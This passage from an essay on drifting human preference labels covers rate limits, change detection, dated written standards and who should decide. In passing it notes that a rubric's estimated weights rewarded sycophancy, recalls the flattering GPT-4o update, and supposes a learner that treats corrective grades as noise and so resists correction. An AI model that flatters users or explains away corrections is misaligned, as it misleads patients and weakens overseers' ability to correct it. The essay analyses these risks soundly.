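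Some researchers have also studied errors that aren't random. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests its method on labels reversed according to answer length, to create a bias towards short answers, and reports better accuracy than earlier noise-resistant methods. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) deals with an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. It removes or gives less weight to the comparisons whose reversal would affect training most. This is a sensible defence against sabotage, but it might also discount labels from the first few doctors to read an important study, since those could be unusually influential too.

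### Forgetting only what has stopped working

A doctor who comes to prefer blunt answers probably still wants them to be accurate, so discounting all the doctor's old grades would also discard useful information about accuracy. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a learner that forgets selectively. It predicts how a user will rate each available answer, shows one, and compares the prediction with the actual rating. If the error is larger than that user's recent average, the learner becomes less certain about answers with similar features and tries more alternatives. Its certainty about other answers stays the same.

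They tested PEARL on ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models. After some initial training, they inverted the ratings of half the users, so that each user's best answer became the worst. PEARL eventually earned an average reward of 0.641 on a scale from 0 to 1. A learner that kept updating but never explored earned 0.601, and the best learner that used only a fixed window of recent data earned 0.560, barely more than choosing at random (0.542). When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL did about as well as the learner that never explored.

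The inverted ratings were correct by design, so the learner that followed them fastest was bound to look best. If half the users had just been tired, the same speed would have been a fault. PEARL's measure of surprise responds strongly after a single unexpected rating, far too soon to know why the rating changed. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy interpret a surprising error as a shift in preferences, but a company could use the same signal to decide which answers to audit first.

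### Limits on the speed of change

A company can also let its system follow the panel slowly. Suppose the system's target for bluntness tracks the panel's approval of bluntness but can move by at most 1 percentage point a week. If approval jumps from 60% to 80% during two exhausting weeks and then falls back, the target rises only to 62% before it returns. The company doesn't need to know that tiredness caused the jump, because the error ends before it can do much damage.

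This suits low-stakes settings if the delay also does little harm. After a sudden but sound revision of 20 points, the system would take 20 weeks to catch up. That may be acceptable for the tone of advice about sleep, but not for a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs.

Limiting how fast the system can change filters out brief errors but lets slow ones through. The panel's approval rose by about 1.8 points a week, so a limit of 2 points would never have restrained the system. The system would still have reached 80% under a limit of 1 point, but nine weeks later. An error of half a point a week stays under either limit and adds up to 26 points in a year. Someone could deliberately choose such a pace to manipulate the system, but even without manipulation, the system may change by the full limit every week if training keeps rewarding bluntness.

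Automatic detectors have trouble with slow errors too. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary learner with a test that restarts it whenever average rewards appear to have changed. The main guarantee requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. The number of observations needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so detecting a shift of 1.8 points takes about 120 times as much data as detecting one of 20. When the test detects a change, the learner starts afresh on the new rewards, so it follows a detected error just as it would follow a revision.

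In the method, the learner regularly tries options it doesn't currently favour, because otherwise it could miss a change in how good they are. This is useful whatever the cause. A system that sticks with gentle answers should likewise keep showing the panel some blunt ones.

To catch slow errors, the company needs a second limit, on the total distance from the last standard it audited. If that limit is 5 points, the panel's drift exceeds it in week 4, and the system stops there until somebody has looked into the cause. The auditor must then compare the panel with the original reference as well as with the previous audit. Otherwise the system can drift another 5 points after each audit.

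### When a slow learner holds people back

A company that slows its learner down to avoid copying errors could also delay the revisions it is waiting for, if the learner influences the people it learns from. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of evolving social norms, a user whose assistant learns at the default speed lags 40 time steps behind the values that best suit their surroundings. If the assistant updates its picture of the user at a fifth of that speed, the lag is 120 steps.

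In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, people took much longer to recover from a sudden change when the assistant combined a strong influence with slow learning. They suggest that when a person has fallen behind, the assistant should both reduce its influence and learn faster. If it only reduces its influence, its picture stays near the old values and later draws the person back towards them.

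Their rule adjusts both quantities according to the distance between the person's values and the best ones. In a simulation, the programmer knows that distance. A company that could measure it for a panel would already know whether the panel's change was an improvement, so the rule can't be used to find out. A more practical lesson from the model is that a system should press its picture of people's values on them less when that picture is uncertain.

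### A written standard with a date

The problem looks different if a written document defines the standard, rather than the grades. The company can write down what the panel should approve, date the document, and change it only by an announced decision that gives reasons. It then trains graders against the current version. If approval of the anchor items rises while the document stays the same, the company treats the rise as error and retrains the graders. If the doctors think the rule is wrong, they can propose an amendment.

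In the earlier notation, the right judgment s can then change only on the date of an amendment, and any other lasting change in the grades counts as a change in b. This rule is a convention, like those testing organisations use to keep scores comparable from year to year. It may be wrong in a particular case, but it replaces guesses about thousands of grades with a few decisions that outsiders can examine.

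Two AI companies publish documents of roughly this kind. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and it has since published dated revisions. In May 2023, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that consisted mainly of short principles, and in January 2026 it replaced this with a much longer document that explains its reasoning. Anyone can compare two versions and see what changed, which is more than an archive of grades allows. But this shows why the company made a change only if the company explains it, and publication doesn't prove that graders apply the current version.

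Even a long document leaves much undecided. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 separately scored items. Excessively harsh feedback is one item and excessively soft feedback is another, so their relative weight partly determines how blunt a system becomes. The researchers estimated starting weights from rankings made by AI models using the constitution as a guide, then changed some of the weights by hand. They found that the estimated weights rewarded sycophancy, and that training with a penalty for it made the models much less sensitive to users' opinions.

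A company could publish and date such weights along with its principles. If it keeps re-estimating them from the panel's latest grades, drift will return through the weights even though the text stays the same. The meaning of the words can also shift. A doctor who has read thousands of blunt answers may conscientiously apply the rule against excessive harshness and still mean something different by "harshness" than before. The document therefore needs graded examples as well as definitions.

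### Rules that lag and authors who drift

The main objection to written rules is that graders learn things that the people who wrote them don't know. In the studies of criteria drift by Shankar and colleagues and by Chopra and colleagues, people discovered what they wanted by grading. If the company retrains its doctors whenever they depart from the rules, it may erase what they have learned.

It can reduce this risk by asking doctors for two verdicts on a sample of answers, one under the current rule and one based on their own view. Suppose the approval rate stays at 60% under the rule but rises to 80% in the doctors' own view. The doctors are still applying the rule but now disagree with it, so the company should ask for their reasons and consider an amendment. If both rates rise to 80%, the doctors may have started to read the rule differently or stopped paying attention to it. Neither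 pattern shows whether their new view is right, but the company won't mistake open disagreement for carelessness.

The people who write the document can drift too. They probably use the system every day and may ask it to help with drafting. Gaebler and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into rubric items, a practical choice for such a large task. But if a company does this with its official standard, a model's reading of the rules becomes part of the rules for later models. The company should have people who rarely use the system review each amendment, and compare the current version with both the previous version and one from several years ago.

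Institutions can also slow down along with the people they listen to. Tomašev and colleagues extend their model to surroundings that partly follow the population's own values, as laws and customs do. The long-run speed of change, as a share of what it would be if the surroundings ignored people's values, is

1 / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

Here κ is how quickly institutions respond to people. As before, w is people's speed of adaptation, α the assistant's pull and λ its learning rate. If κ equals w, the speed is one half without the assistant's influence, one third with the default settings, and one seventh if the assistant learns at a fifth of the default rate. A written standard could get stuck this way if its writers consult doctors whom the company has trained on it and who spend their days reading answers that follow it.

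In another extension of the model, values that a developer sets centrally pull communities towards one another, even if they have little contact. Patients in one country may want a blunter doctor than patients in another, and a single worldwide rule about tone would gradually get both used to the same tone. The developer could keep general principles in the main document and let local panels decide on tone.

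### Who should decide?

The main argument for letting the learner decide is scale. PEARL follows 1,500 people separately, and no committee could review every change in each person's taste. A learner can also respond within minutes, combine more evidence than a manager could read, and apply the same threshold every time. Designers' own standards drift, and designers may have commercial reasons to prefer one standard. OpenAI's staff released the flattering GPT-4o update because users liked it, despite expert testers' doubts.

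The case for the designers begins with the thresholds. Whether p must exceed 0.25 or 0.75 depends on how bad each mistake would be for patients, and that can't be learned from the grades. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should align with a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither, or an average of the two, and answer that it depends on whether the change was arbitrary or reflected new values. Ghafouri and colleagues consider it a political question whose judgments count as human values and how those judgments were produced. A company should have to answer such questions in public, and it can't do so by pointing to an algorithm.

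Letting a learner decide which corrections to ignore is also dangerous. Suppose tired doctors have taught it to write harshly, and a few rested doctors then give its answers low grades. A learner that follows the majority may treat the rested doctors' grades as noise. It becomes harder for anyone to correct as it gets better at explaining away disagreement.

Where a mistake could do lasting harm, I think people should decide before the learner adopts a new standard. If the standard is for medical advice, those people should include patients. The learner can still follow an individual user's taste in sentence length without asking, report when a panel's judgments have drifted, and request an audit when it is likely to be worth the effort.

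Designers can't hand the decision over completely, because they choose the algorithm and its settings. An engineer who sets γ to 0.8 has decided that a doctor's grade from three weeks ago counts for about half as much as one from this week. If nobody consulted the doctors or their patients, the engineer alone has made a decision about medical standards, perhaps without noticing.
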